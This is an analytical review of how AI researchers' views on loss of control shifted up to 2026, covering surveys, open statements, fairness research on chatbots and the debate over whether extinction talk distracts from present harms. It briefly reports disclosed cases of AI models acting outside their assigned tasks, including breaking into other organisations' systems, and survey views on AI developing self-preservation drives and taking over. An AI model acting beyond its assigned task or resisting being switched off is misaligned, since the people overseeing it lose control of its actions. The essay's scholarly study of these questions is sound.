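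Statements from two smaller groups of senior scientists were more specific. In October 2023, Hinton, Bengio and other academics warned that people might irreversibly lose control of autonomous AI (The Next Web, *‘We may irreversibly lose control of autonomous AI,’ warn top academics*, 2023). In September 2024, three Turing Award winners and a dozen or so other scientists said that "loss of human control" or malicious use could cause a catastrophe for all of humanity (Fortune, 2024).

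In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute went further with a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms all humans at practically every mental task. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that the work could be done safely and controllably and the public strongly supported it. Hinton and Bengio signed again, this time alongside politicians, religious figures and celebrities, including Prince Harry and the American political strategist Steve Bannon.

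Only employees of the companies building the most advanced AI could sign *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement published on 28 July. According to the statement, these companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and capabilities might then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the results. The signers asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. They did not ask any company to slow down yet. The tools are for slowing development "if it ever becomes necessary" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The signers included Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist of OpenAI, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, commented that the plan would work only internationally and that a bad version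 could make things worse.

The requests were first for a temporary pause, then for general attention, then for a ban, and then for tools that governments might never use, so they did not get steadily stronger. The new development in 2026 was the number of people inside the companies who signed a statement about the speed of their own work.

### Why signatures do not add up to a share

Signature counts do not measure what share of a group is concerned. Anyone could sign the March 2023 letter, which drew more than 30,000 signatures, but only employees of a few companies could sign *Pacing the Frontier*, which had 1,386 on its later copy. The lower count is therefore not evidence that concern collapsed.

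The share of employees who signed the employees' statement could in principle be calculated, since the companies know how many people they employ. But the signers are "employees", who may work in research, law or sales. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a copy of the list from the day of publication, lists 1,134 signatories, of whom 267 withheld their names. Outsiders cannot sort those 267 by occupation. The total grew by 215 between late July and mid-September, which might reflect new concern or more people hearing about the statement.

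Missing signatures are even harder to interpret, because a count does not distinguish between reasons for not signing. Hinton did not sign the pause letter, because he did not want to criticise Google or other companies publicly while he still worked at Google. LeCun rejected the letter's premise, and some fairness scholars objected that it passed over harms that were already happening.

### What insiders said in 2026

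In September 2026 several researchers left leading AI companies and gave loss of control as a reason. Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, said that the rush towards self-improving superintelligence was "gambling with our lives" (Chivers, 2026, *AI researchers say industry is ‘gambling with our lives’*). He complained that Anthropic thought itself the only responsible company and was therefore racing to reach superintelligence first. Josh Engels left Google DeepMind, and Joe Benton left Anthropic, to join METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Pachocki stayed at OpenAI but wrote that "racing forward at all costs seems absurd" to anyone who has understood the stakes (Axios, 2026, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*).

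One reason these researchers give is the disclosures during 2026 that AI models had acted outside their assigned tasks, in some cases breaking into other organisations' computer systems. *Why are the people building the most powerful AI so worried* (Huo, 2026) links the alarm to one such incident and to researchers' belief that safety work is falling behind. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* says the incidents and the researchers' own warnings moved self-improving AI to the centre of public debate. *一边警告AI失控一边继续训练* (Liu, 2026) cautions that many of the alarming behaviours appeared in extreme situations that researchers had built to provoke them.

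These statements show that some people became more worried, but less clearly that they changed their minds. Liu reports that Engels had long put the chance of losing control of AI above 20%, and that recent events made Engels more worried. In 2026, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance that AI leads to human extinction at 10% or more and called this "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. That estimate would have been ordinary in 2023, when about half of those who answered the AI Impacts survey's direct questions about extinction or similar disempowerment gave 10% or more.

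As with Hinton and Bengio, the larger change seems to be in timing. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Paul Christiano, who has worked on AI safety for many years, said in November 2026 that AI systems might take over within six to twelve months and called for a pause. Mowshowitz also notes that many people are sceptical.

Some people in the industry suspect that companies talk about catastrophe to advertise how powerful their models are. Liu quotes Coxon's denial that the warnings are a marketing stunt. The suspicion is less plausible for resignations than for warnings from the companies themselves. In June 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic warned of the risks of recursive self-improvement and urged companies to consider slowing down or pausing. By November the institute had published *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race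 to recursive self-improvement* (2026). Whatever the motive for the warnings, the press covers researchers who resign in alarm but not colleagues who see no cause for it, so a run of resignations is weak evidence of opinion across a company, and weaker evidence of opinion across the field.

### One worry in the researcher's own words

The University College London (UCL) survey reached far more of the field. O'Donovan and colleagues gathered 43,325 papers posted to the preprint site arXiv between January 2020 and February 2024, in categories covering AI, machine learning, computer vision and language. They found 165,226 authors and emailed 99,516 of them, chosen at random. The survey ran in English only, from 20 June to 22 July 2024, and respondents were not paid.

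The team reports a response rate of 7.6%, counting the 7,595 people who started the survey. It analysed 4,260 completed surveys from people who had confirmed their consent. These made up 4.3% of those invited, which is why Grace puts the rate at 4%. Of the respondents, 77% worked in universities or research organisations and the rest in companies or the public sector. A quarter worked in the United States, 11% in Britain and 8% in China.

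The key question was "What one thing most worries you about AI?" It gave no list of options. 3,718 people wrote something, and the team sorted their answers by hand into 51 categories, allowing up to three per answer. Karanam, in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, who did most of the sorting, acknowledges that this involved subjective judgement. The most common categories, and those closest to loss of control, were:

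| Category | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Impact on jobs | 7.1% |
| Public understanding of AI | 5.4% |
| Bias | 4.5% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |
| Advanced AI | 2.0% |
| Unspecified safety fears | 1.6% |
| Disempowerment | 1.0% |

O'Donovan and colleagues use the figure for existential risk, which they round to 3%, to counter the prominence of extinction in public debate. The figure shows that few researchers thought of extinction first, but it leaves out those who worried about control without mentioning extinction. The last five categories in the table add up to 12.0%. Since one answer could fall into several categories, the share of researchers who named at least one of these five is between 4% and 12%. At the top of that range, worries about advanced AI and its control would have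 been more common than malicious use, the largest single category.

Combining related categories also increases the share of answers about how people use AI. The team found that nearly 25% of answers mentioned malicious use, misuse, overuse or uncritical use of AI. Worry about what people do with AI was therefore at least twice as common as worry about what AI might do by itself, however the categories are drawn. Of the respondents, 87% said that AI's benefits outweigh or balance its risks.

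Half of respondents agreed that AGI is inevitable. They were more likely than those who disagreed to name existential risk or alignment as their main worry (5% to 1%) and less likely to name hype (2% to 10%). Yet they also favoured faster development and were more likely to see more benefits than risks overall (Tech Brew, 2025). Expecting AGI seems to make people take both its promise and its danger more seriously, so a field that came to expect it sooner need not become more pessimistic on average.

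### Familiarity with safety ideas

Field ran a survey to try to explain why experts disagree. It went to 1,090 people, mostly researchers with papers at the NeurIPS conference, and 111 answered. Field also invited about 100 doctoral students, about 20 LinkedIn contacts, and safety researchers from a Cambridge fellowship Field belonged to. Respondents rated how well they knew four concepts from AI safety and four from ordinary machine learning, and how much they agreed with nine statements.

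Seventy-seven percent of respondents agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated, and 42% that AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about. At least a fifth must have agreed with both of the first two statements, so agreeing that researchers should be concerned seems to be a weak sign of a respondent's own concern.

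Respondents disagreed about the premises of Hinton's and Bengio's argument. Fifty-one percent expected sufficiently advanced AI to develop drives for self-preservation and control, while 37% expected future AI to be a tool without goals of its own, and 35% thought people could always switch off a system that behaved badly. Answers to such statements tended to be correlated. Field describes two camps, one that sees AI as a controllable tool and one that sees it as an uncontrollable agent.

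The first camp knew less about safety research. Among all respondents, 63% had at most heard of instrumental convergence, compared with 2% for logistic regression, a basic statistical method. (Field writes in the abstract that only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, which conflicts with the 37% who knew at least a little about it.) Field concludes that people who want to communicate AI safety should begin by explaining its basic concepts.

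That advice assumes that learning about safety makes researchers more concerned. Concerned researchers could equally be more likely to read about safety, or people who find the ideas weak could stop reading early. Recruiting fellows of a safety programme adds to the problem, because they are bound to be both familiar with safety and concerned about it. Field also randomly assigned respondents one of four short passages and asked for their views before and after reading, which is the right kind of test for whether exposure changes minds. But with only 111 respondents, fewer than 30 read each passage, too few to detect anything except a large effect.

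The comparisons between professions use even fewer respondents. All nine average scores for safety researchers are multiples of one seventh, so they probably come from seven people. Even the 77% for the whole sample has a margin of error of about eight points, which does not account for any bias from the 90% of invited people who did not answer.

### Why the results look so different

| Survey | Respondents | Question | Result |
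|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, late 2023 | 2,778 authors at leading venues | How likely is extinction or similar disempowerment through loss of control? | Median of 10% |
| UCL, mid-2024 | 4,260 authors of preprints | What one thing most worries you? | 3.4% named existential risk, 4.0% alignment and control |
| Field, published 2025 | 111 people, mostly academics | Should technical researchers be concerned about catastrophic risks? | 77% agreed |

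A researcher whose one stated worry was "fake news" could still contribute to all three results. The open question asks for only one worry, so it measures what comes to mind first and leaves out the rest, whereas a prompted question measures what people will endorse once they have thought of it. The two formats can give very different results. When UCL asked respondents to choose harms from a list, disinformation, use of data without consent and cybercrime came top, although privacy had accounted for only 4.0% of the open answers.

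Researchers in industry and academia seem to differ little in their concern about these risks. Karanam reports that the 3% figure for existential risk was about the same in both groups. In Field's sample, the 14 or so people in industry were slightly more likely than academics to call catastrophic risks overstated. The alarmed employees of 2026 come from a handful of frontier companies, and most people who work on machine learning in industry are employed elsewhere.

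Another limit of UCL's survey is that it describes the field as it was in the summer of 2024, so its results cannot contradict a claim about 2026. The survey closed two months before OpenAI released the first of its reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and two years before the disclosures about models acting outside their tasks.

A later survey suggests greater concern. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported in November 2026 that more than half of the AI researchers surveyed favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. The closest earlier figure is from the 2023 AI Impacts survey, in which roughly a third of respondents preferred slower global progress in AI to the current or a faster pace. Such a rise would be the best evidence so far that opinion in the field has shifted.

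The two figures are not directly comparable, though. The 2023 question was about AI progress in general, and a researcher can want faster progress in medical AI and slower progress at the frontier. "Slowing or stopping" also groups people who would accept a modest delay with people who want the work to end. Most importantly, the meaning of "more than half" depends on who was asked and how the question was worded, and readers can't learn either from a one-line summary of a poll. If the respondents were a random sample of published authors, opinion in the field has probably shifted a lot since 2023, but volunteers who answered a call for views on catastrophic risk could have produced the same majority without any shift in the field.

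## Fairness scholars and the harms of generative AI

Fairness scholars have no counterpart to the AI Impacts surveys. Laufer and colleagues ran their survey before ChatGPT came out and do not seem to have repeated it. Most of the evidence on whether priorities changed therefore comes from what fairness scholars measured and argued about, which is harder to compare across years than survey results.

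### Measuring decisions

Before 2022 the field mostly studied classifiers, programs that sort people into categories such as "approve" and "deny". The simplest test of a classifier is demographic parity, which it passes if it selects the same share of every group. Suppose a program picks job applicants for interview and selects 30 of 100 men and 20 of 100 women. Fairlearn, a software toolkit for testing classifiers, subtracts the lowest selection rate from the highest, which gives a gap of 10 percentage points. It can also divide the lowest rate by the highest, which gives a ratio of 0.67.

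The ratio is popular partly because American employment guidelines include a threshold for it. Under the "four-fifths rule" in the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), agencies generally treat a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. The program in the example would have had to select 24 women to reach this threshold. But *Limitations of the “Four-Fifths Rule” and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness* points out that the test is crude and that failing it does not establish discrimination in law.

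Demographic parity also doesn't account for who was qualified. If exactly 30 of the men and 20 of the women were qualified, and the program picked those 50 people, it would make no mistakes and still miss parity by 10 points. Other measures compare how often a classifier is wrong about each group, but mathematicians had shown by 2017 that several of these measures cannot all be satisfied at once under realistic conditions. Fairness scholars spent a good deal of effort on such conflicts, which was one reason some of them complained that the field neglected regulation. They were making these complaints before anyone accused ChatGPT's critics of neglecting urgent problems.

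### Why demographic parity does not fit a chatbot

To test for demographic parity, a researcher needs a record of the decision made about each person. A chatbot that writes a job applicant's cover letter makes no such decision. The letter may emphasize a woman's warmth where it would have emphasized a man's results, and this may keep her from getting the job, but the employer makes the hiring decision later and elsewhere.

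A researcher could count the women among the invented chief executives in a hundred AI-generated pictures, but it is unclear what to compare the count with. Anthis, Lum and colleagues (2024) note in *The Impossibility of Fair LLMs* that scholars had already failed to settle this question for search engines, where results for "CEO" could show equal numbers of men and women or match the proportions among real chief executives in the user's area.

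Fairness research had mostly protected people being assessed, but with chatbots the person at risk is often also the user. In *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, an OpenAI study of its own models, Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2024) point out that people probably use chatbots more to write their own résumés than to screen other people's. The team generated replies to the first messages of real conversations under different user names, then had a language model check the differences for harmful stereotypes. Across random English prompts, fewer than 0.1% of pairs of replies showed a harmful gender stereotype. The rate was highest for writing stories, at over 2% for the oldest model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, and under 1% for the others.

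Those rates are low, and the team found no significant difference in the quality of replies. But its automated judge agreed with human raters less closely on race than on gender. Outsiders also cannot rerun the test, because the conversations are private, and swapping names misses any bias triggered by how people write.

### Can a general-purpose model be fair at all?

Anthis and colleagues consider several definitions of fairness that researchers had developed for narrower systems, and argue that no general-purpose language model can meet them.

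One common approach to fairness is to hide sensitive information from the system. A lender can delete the gender column from a spreadsheet, but nobody can delete gender or nationality from a vast collection of ordinary text. Trying to do so also damages the text. Anthis and colleagues give the example of a sentence saying that Alice grew up in Portugal and so had an easy time on a trip to South America. Without "Portugal", the reader can no longer infer that she probably went to Brazil.

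Fairness measures such as demographic parity need a defined population. Researchers can check a court's risk score against the people in the one jurisdiction it serves, but a language model serves people everywhere, for many purposes. Anthis and colleagues cite a proof that no nontrivial model can be fair across all the populations it might serve. Whether a model should use a sensitive attribute also depends on the purpose. A lender should probably ignore an applicant's gender, but a doctor may need to know whether a patient could be pregnant. Removing every attribute that is sensitive in some setting would leave the model with little use in any setting.

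Another difficulty is that two models that are each fair on their own can be unfair when they are combined, for example by having a chatbot rewrite a user's request and pass it to an image generator.

The argument is narrower than the paper's title suggests. Anthis and colleagues did not develop it mathematically, and they accept that someone may devise a new definition of fairness that avoids these problems. They also did not measure how close a real model could come to meeting the existing definitions. A model that missed parity by half a point in every tested use would still count as unfair, though few people would worry about so small a gap.

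They conclude that researchers should test models in particular contexts, and most of the replies are about how to do this. In *Position*, Vladimirova, Franceschi and Issenhuth (2026) respond to the view that fairness is a matter for each application and its users. They argue that even if every company tunes a model to its own setting, auditors still need to compare results across settings. Auditors can't do this at present because researchers choose different prompts and scoring methods and often don't report them fully. The paper proposes a "fairness card" that would state these choices for any model whose developer claims it is fair. It concedes that a company could fill in the card honestly and still pick prompts that make its model look fair.

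Some researchers have tried to adapt the idea of fairness to generative AI. *Toward Valid Measurement Of (Un)fairness For Generative AI* (2025) breaks a claim of unfairness into the harm or benefit at stake, the factors that should decide who gets it, and the factors that should not. If a model writes reference letters, for example, the harm might be a weak letter, which should depend on the person's achievements and not on their gender. The claim can then be tested, provided people agree on which factors should count.

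*Causally Fair Generation with Large Language Models* (Okanović, Hoefler and Plečko, 2026) presents a method that removes some causes of a disparity and keeps others. In its example, an analyst gives a model a person's age and sex and asks for a story that includes the person's education, employment and salary. The analyst wants to remove any direct effect of sex on salary but keep the effect that runs through education. Forcing men's and women's salaries to match would erase both effects. The method instead estimates the effects from census data, removes the direct one, and has the model write the story using the adjusted values.

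That is more precise than demographic parity, but it requires suitable population data, a diagram of what causes what, and someone to decide which effects are legitimate. All of these depend on the task, so the method supports Anthis and colleagues' case for testing in context more than it undermines their case against general fairness. Evidence that a model which is fair in one use is usually fair in others would undermine the case against general fairness. In *HALF*, Mekky, El Herraoui and colleagues (2025) tested eight models in nine areas of application, weighting each result by how serious the harm would be, and found that no model was consistently fair across areas. Reasoning models did better in medical decision support but worse in education.

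### Much of the list predates ChatGPT

Fairness scholars had described many of the harms of generative AI well before ChatGPT was released. The best-known example is "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, presented at the field's main conference in March 2021. Google, where Gebru and Mitchell worked, objected to the paper, and both had left the company by the time it appeared.

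"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" described a language model as a "stochastic parrot", a system that stitches together word sequences from its training data without any reference to meaning. Because the text is fluent, readers supply the meaning themselves and may trust the output too much. The paper also argued that text scraped from the internet overrepresents young men from rich countries, so a larger dataset isn't necessarily more diverse. Its discussion of energy was partly about fairness, asking whether people in the Maldives or Sudan should bear the climate costs of ever larger English models when nobody was building similar models for their languages.

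Laura Weidinger and colleagues, mostly at DeepMind, put together a much longer list in December 2021. It had 21 risks from language models in six areas:

- discrimination, exclusion and toxicity
- leaks of private or dangerous information
- misinformation
- malicious uses
- harms from treating a chatbot as if it were a person
- effects on jobs, access and the environment

Damage to creative professions was already among the 21 risks on the list. A revised version of the list, presented at the fairness conference in June 2022, separated risks that researchers had observed from those they anticipated.

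Fairness scholars therefore already knew about these problems when ChatGPT was released. ChatGPT let them study the problems in a product with a mass audience and observe some of the harms they had predicted. Both taxonomies were about language models, so they included little about images. They also described harms without ranking them, so they don't show which ones the field considered most important in 2022.

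### Stereotypes in text and images

After 2022, representational harm became much easier to study because anyone could ask an image generator for a nurse or a criminal and see whom it drew. In February 2024, Google's Gemini made the opposite error when it drew racially diverse Nazi soldiers. Google had apparently tried to keep it from drawing white men by default, without accounting for historical context.

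Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, trace such failures to a habit of treating any difference between groups as bias. They reviewed 37 fairness benchmarks for language models and found that a model could get a perfect score on 32 of them by ignoring group differences. They then wrote 16,000 questions, half of which require the model to tell groups apart. One asks whether a synagogue hiring an executive director may restrict its search to Presbyterians, to Reform Jews, or to neither. A model guessing at random would recognise a third of the real differences. According to *AI's Fairness Problem*, an article on the study from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, two models with nearly perfect scores on popular older benchmarks rarely scored above 0.75 out of 1 on the new ones. Common methods for reducing bias made the scores worse.

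Some of the new questions have factual answers, but others depend on values, such as which groups deserve extra effort to increase their numbers in an occupation. Wang and colleagues accept this and advise users to choose the parts of the test that fit their purpose. A low score on the questions that depend on values may reflect a disagreement about values rather than a defect in the model.

The choice of test matters even when people agree on the values. Vladimirova and colleagues showed this by auditing Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. They asked it for four kinds of text about Christian and Muslim men and women in four occupations (chief executive, nurse, engineer and teacher). They phrased each request five ways and varied how random the model's word choices were. They ran each combination five times, which gave 3,200 outputs, or 200 for each pairing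 of group and kind of text. They then counted how many outputs contained words from a list of stereotypes, and set an alert for when any group's share exceeded 5%.

| Kind of text requested | Highest share of outputs with a stereotype keyword, among the four groups | Result of the 5% test |
|---|---|---|
| Description of a job applicant | 6.5% | Fails |
| Continuation of a story | 23% | Fails for every group |
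| Notes on a workplace incident | 13% | Fails |
| Human resources memo | 4% | Passes for every group |

The model would have passed an audit that used only memos and failed one that used only stories. With 200 outputs per group, the 6.5% for job applicants is too close to the threshold to be conclusive, but the difference between stories and memos is far too large to be due to chance.

The test is crude because it counts keywords, and a story about a Muslim nurse is more likely to contain such words than a memo is, whether or not the story is demeaning. It also measures how common the words are rather than how much the groups differ. When the team pooled all four kinds of text, the groups looked nearly the same, so a demographic parity test on the pooled outputs would have found little wrong and might have missed a problem that affected every group.

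### Dialect prejudice

Developers have become better at stopping models from saying openly racist things, but in 2024 Valentin Hofmann and colleagues reported in *Nature* that models could still be prejudiced against people for how they write. The team tested models with about 2,000 tweets in African American English, each paired with a version in standard American English that meant the same thing (such as "I be so happy" and "I am so happy"), and never mentioned race in the prompts.

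The researchers inserted each text into sentences about its speaker and measured which words the models predicted would come next. The five models included GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and GPT-4. The models linked speakers of African American English with more negative traits and less prestigious jobs. In one experiment, the models had to judge a defendant based only on a text in one of the two dialects. They convicted 68.7% of the speakers of African American English and 62.1% of the others. When choosing between a life sentence and death for first-degree murder, they chose death for 27.7% of the speakers of African American English and 22.8% of the others.

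The experiment shows that the dialect alone was enough to change the judgement, but its numbers don't estimate what would happen in a trial, because courts don't sentence people on the basis of a tweet. The models trained on human feedback produced much more positive statements about Black people when prompted directly, but still showed the prejudice about dialect. A company that tested only for open racism would therefore have thought the problem mostly solved. Newer models may behave differently, so the experiment is worth repeating.

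Employers can use a language model to screen applicants, and a model that rates applicants lower because of their dialect may keep them from getting a job. The field's original concern about allocative harm therefore remained relevant after chatbots arrived.

### Sexual deepfakes, labour, creators' work and energy

Sexual deepfakes were common before ChatGPT. In 2019 the company Deeptrace found about 14,700 deepfake videos online, 96% of them pornographic. Making one then took some skill and many pictures of the victim. By 2024 cheap apps could do it from a single photograph, and teenagers were using them on classmates. In May 2025 the United States made it a federal crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI. In January 2026 several governments began to investigate X after its chatbot Grok produced sexualised pictures of real women at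 users' request. Most victims are women, but the harm doesn't fit neatly into either of the field's main categories. A fake nude of a student doesn't deny the student a job or loan, and it mostly harms that student as an individual rather than a group.

Data workers' conditions became a prominent topic in January 2023, when *Time* reported that workers in Kenya had earned less than $2 an hour labelling descriptions of violence and sexual abuse for OpenAI. The labels helped train a filter that kept such material out of ChatGPT. Making the chatbot safer for users had therefore harmed some of the workers who helped build it, and no test of its output would reveal that harm. Scholars had written about such hidden labour for years, but mainly in content moderation and online piecework.

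Fairness researchers had already asked whether search engines give the people who produce content a fair share of attention, and generative AI's use of creators' work raises the question again. Anthis and colleagues show how chatbots change it. If someone asks a chatbot for coffee shops in San Francisco, researchers can still check whether the answer treats the shops fairly. But if someone asks how to roast coffee beans, the chatbot can answer from what websites have published without sending them any visitors. No website then gets any exposure, so the answer would satisfy a measure of equal exposure. Writers and artists have mostly pursued this complaint through copyright lawsuits. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle one over pirated books.

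Research on environmental harm has moved from training towards everyday use. "Stochastic Parrots" had cited an estimate that one method of designing and training a language model could emit 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide. In 2023 a team at the University of California estimated that training GPT-3 could have evaporated 700,000 litres of fresh water in Microsoft's American data centres. Each model is trained once, but hundreds of millions of people now use chatbots every week. The International Energy Agency estimated that data centres used about 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024, and AI accounted for only part of that. The fairness question is mostly local, because people who live near a data centre share its water and power grid whether or not they use the product.

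All of these topics have become more prominent since 2022, in research and often in law. Nobody has asked fairness scholars to rank these topics against biased hiring or lending, so there is no good evidence that they replaced the field's earlier priorities.

### The distraction argument

The pause letter of March 2023 cited "Stochastic Parrots" as support, but the paper's authors rejected the letter in a joint statement. They said it focused on imaginary "powerful digital minds" and ignored harms that were already happening, including the exploitation of workers, the mass taking of data, and the concentration of power in a few companies. They asked for regulation requiring companies to disclose how they build their systems. Mitchell said in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that "ignoring active harms right now is a privilege" that some people do not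 have.

Kate Crawford and Ryan Calo had already made this complaint in *Nature* in 2016, writing that fears about AI's future were drawing attention away from systems already in use. In June 2023 the journal's editors told people to stop talking about an AI doomsday. *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to that editorial, appeals to the risk-management principle that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. That is a reason to pay attention to extinction, but it doesn't answer the charge that doing so takes attention away from other people.

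The charge is causal, so evidence can count for or against it. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) sets out its steps and finds several doubtful. One step is that talk of extinction brings more hype and investment to AI, but ChatGPT may have brought the investment, which then made people worry about extinction. Even if the talk did attract money, it would not follow that anyone neglected present harms as a result, since companies have their own reasons to care about harms that embarrass them.

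Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the claim on the public in three online experiments between February and June 2024. The 10,800 participants were all American except 1,500 British people in the second experiment. Some participants read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read headlines about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that only the content would differ. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes and, in the second and third experiments, how likely these outcomes were and how much they would matter.

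People who read the headlines about existential risk rated AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Their concern about immediate harms did not consistently fall. In the first experiment, they also rated AI as more capable of causing those harms, though the effect was weaker in the third. In every group of the third experiment, people considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

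One result, from the second experiment, suggested distraction. People who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for the number of hypotheses tested. In the third and largest experiment, they rated it 0.11 points higher, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The average of the two results is a drop of about 0.16 points, which would be small even if real.

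A few headlines about extinction do not seem to make ordinary people care less about bias or misinformation. The experiments are much weaker evidence about the effect of years of such headlines, and participants did not have to choose between risks, since they could rate every one a ten. Foundations with fixed budgets, governments with limited room on a summit agenda and doctoral students picking a topic do have to choose. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI as human, similarly argues that Hoes and Gilardi's results count against distraction in individuals but leave open its effects on funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

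The limited evidence about institutions is mixed. At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, three of the four discussions of risk were about subjects linked to catastrophe, and one covered democracy, civil rights and fairness together. But the American executive order on AI, issued that same week, dealt at length with bias, fraud, privacy and jobs, and ten American foundations pledged more than $200 million for work mostly on present harms. Research on bias also kept growing. *Whose fairness?* (Shrestha, Gautam and colleagues, 2026) examined a collection with nearly three times as many papers from 2025 as from 2021. None of this shows what would have happened without the talk of extinction, because both kinds of work could have grown while one took money that the other would have received.

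An institution can also make bias less visible without anyone deciding that it matters less. The International AI Safety Report no longer has a section on bias, and whatever the reasons, a minister who reads only that report will now learn less about discrimination than a year earlier. The concern in "Stochastic Parrots" is closer to this than to anything Hoes and Gilardi could have measured.

### Taking up safety, or refusing it

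Some scholars connected present harms to existential risk before ChatGPT was released. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that the social and political effects of existing AI could worsen other existential risks, even if no system escapes human control. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, who worked on both of Weidinger's taxonomies, has since developed a similar idea. Kasirzadeh contrasts a sudden takeover by a superintelligent system with an "accumulative" route, in which many smaller harms weaken institutions until they collapse under a shock they would once have survived. If that is right, work on misinformation or discrimination is also work on existential risk. But almost any social problem could contribute in this way, so the idea gives little guidance on what to do first.

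Other fairness researchers have borrowed methods from AI safety without taking up its predictions. Anthis and colleagues suggest using techniques for aligning models with human preferences, including training on human feedback, to check fairness across more situations than people could examine by hand. They warn that a model used this way could reinforce its own blind spots. OpenAI's test with swapped names gives the idea some support, since stereotypes were roughly three to twelve times more common before the final stage of training than after it.

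Vladimirova and colleagues doubt that better alignment will make models fair by default. Developers usually train a model to satisfy people on average, and the average can improve while the worst-served group falls further behind. Safety filters may also be more likely to refuse requests that mention a particular religion or nationality. The team's own audit found almost no refusals for any group, but it tested only one small model, with fairly harmless requests.

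Other scholars reject the framing altogether. Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres argued in 2024 that the pursuit of artificial general intelligence grew out of ideologies with roots in eugenics, and that engineers should build systems with a defined purpose, which they can test. In *Scientific American* in 2023, Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna called for attention to real harms over "end-of-humanity hype", and they made the case at book length in 2025. In their view, anyone who debates whether AI might take over has already accepted the companies' account of how powerful their products are.

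The claim that loss of control is purely hypothetical is now the weakest part of this position, because companies disclosed break-ins by AI models in 2026. The demand for systems with a defined purpose does not depend on that claim. A narrow system gives an auditor a known population and a known decision to examine, both of which demographic parity requires, and it is also easier to contain.

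## What counts of research papers show

Because research papers are dated, anyone can count how many covered each topic before and after ChatGPT's release. This is useful in fields such as algorithmic fairness, where nobody seems to have run the same survey in both periods. The counts can help show whether researchers replaced their old topics or only added new ones.

A risk can seem to gain priority when measured by the number of papers about it, but lose priority when measured by their share of all papers. If a conference grows from 200 papers to 800 and its papers on bias from 20 to 40, the number of bias papers doubles but their share falls from 10% to 5%. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research*, counted 8,733 papers at five leading conferences in 2022 and 19,800 in 2025, so the number of papers on a topic had to more than double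 in three years for the topic to keep its share at those conferences.

According to figures collected in *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026), three AI ethics conferences (FAccT, AIES and EAAMO) published 300 papers in 2022 and 459 in 2025, a rise of 53%. But their share of all papers at ten AI conferences fell from 3.5% to 2.3% over the same period.

The share of papers about bias could fall either because researchers replaced bias with newer topics or because they only added topics. The number of papers about bias should have fallen in the first case but not in the second.

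### The sudden turn to language models

Khanbayov and Kurban's count covers 80,814 papers from 2017 to 2025, at three general machine learning conferences (NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR), one on computer vision and one on language processing (ACL). A program extracted key phrases from each paper's title and author-supplied keywords, and the team merged variants such as "LLM" and "large language models". Up to 2022, fewer than 340 papers a year had "language model" among their key phrases. The number rose to 944 in 2023 and 3,720 in 2025, and the share of papers rose from under 4% to 19%. Papers on diffusion models, the method behind many image generators, rose from about 128 in 2022 to 2,101 in 2025.

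Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, grew smoothly over the same years, but language models overtook it as the most common topic in 2024. Some older topics persisted. Machine translation, once a leading subject at ACL, peaked at 64 papers in 2019 and has been roughly flat since 2022.

Other methods give very different levels. *Brainrot* (Chalkidis and Søgaard, 2026) searched titles and abstracts for keywords at NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR and the ACL family of conferences, and found that generative AI grew from about 15% of papers in 2022 to about 50% in 2025. It counted any paper that mentioned its keywords, while Khanbayov and Kurban counted only papers with a key phrase about language models. The level in any one study therefore means little, but both found a steep rise.

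These counts show that researchers changed which technology they worked on. A paper on language models may be about making them faster, so growth in the number of such papers is not by itself evidence that risk priorities changed.

### Bias papers grew in number and lost share

The number of papers about bias has not fallen. Shrestha and colleagues searched five publication databases and FAccT's proceedings, added papers by following citations, and sorted 692 papers by hand into five domains. Their collection has 53 papers from 2021, 145 from 2023, 154 from 2024 and 156 from 2025. The growth after 2022 came mainly from two domains, general methods for measuring and reducing bias (319 papers over the whole period) and language models and language processing (151). Papers on health care appeared at a steady pace. Researchers evidently took up bias in language models while continuing the older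 work.

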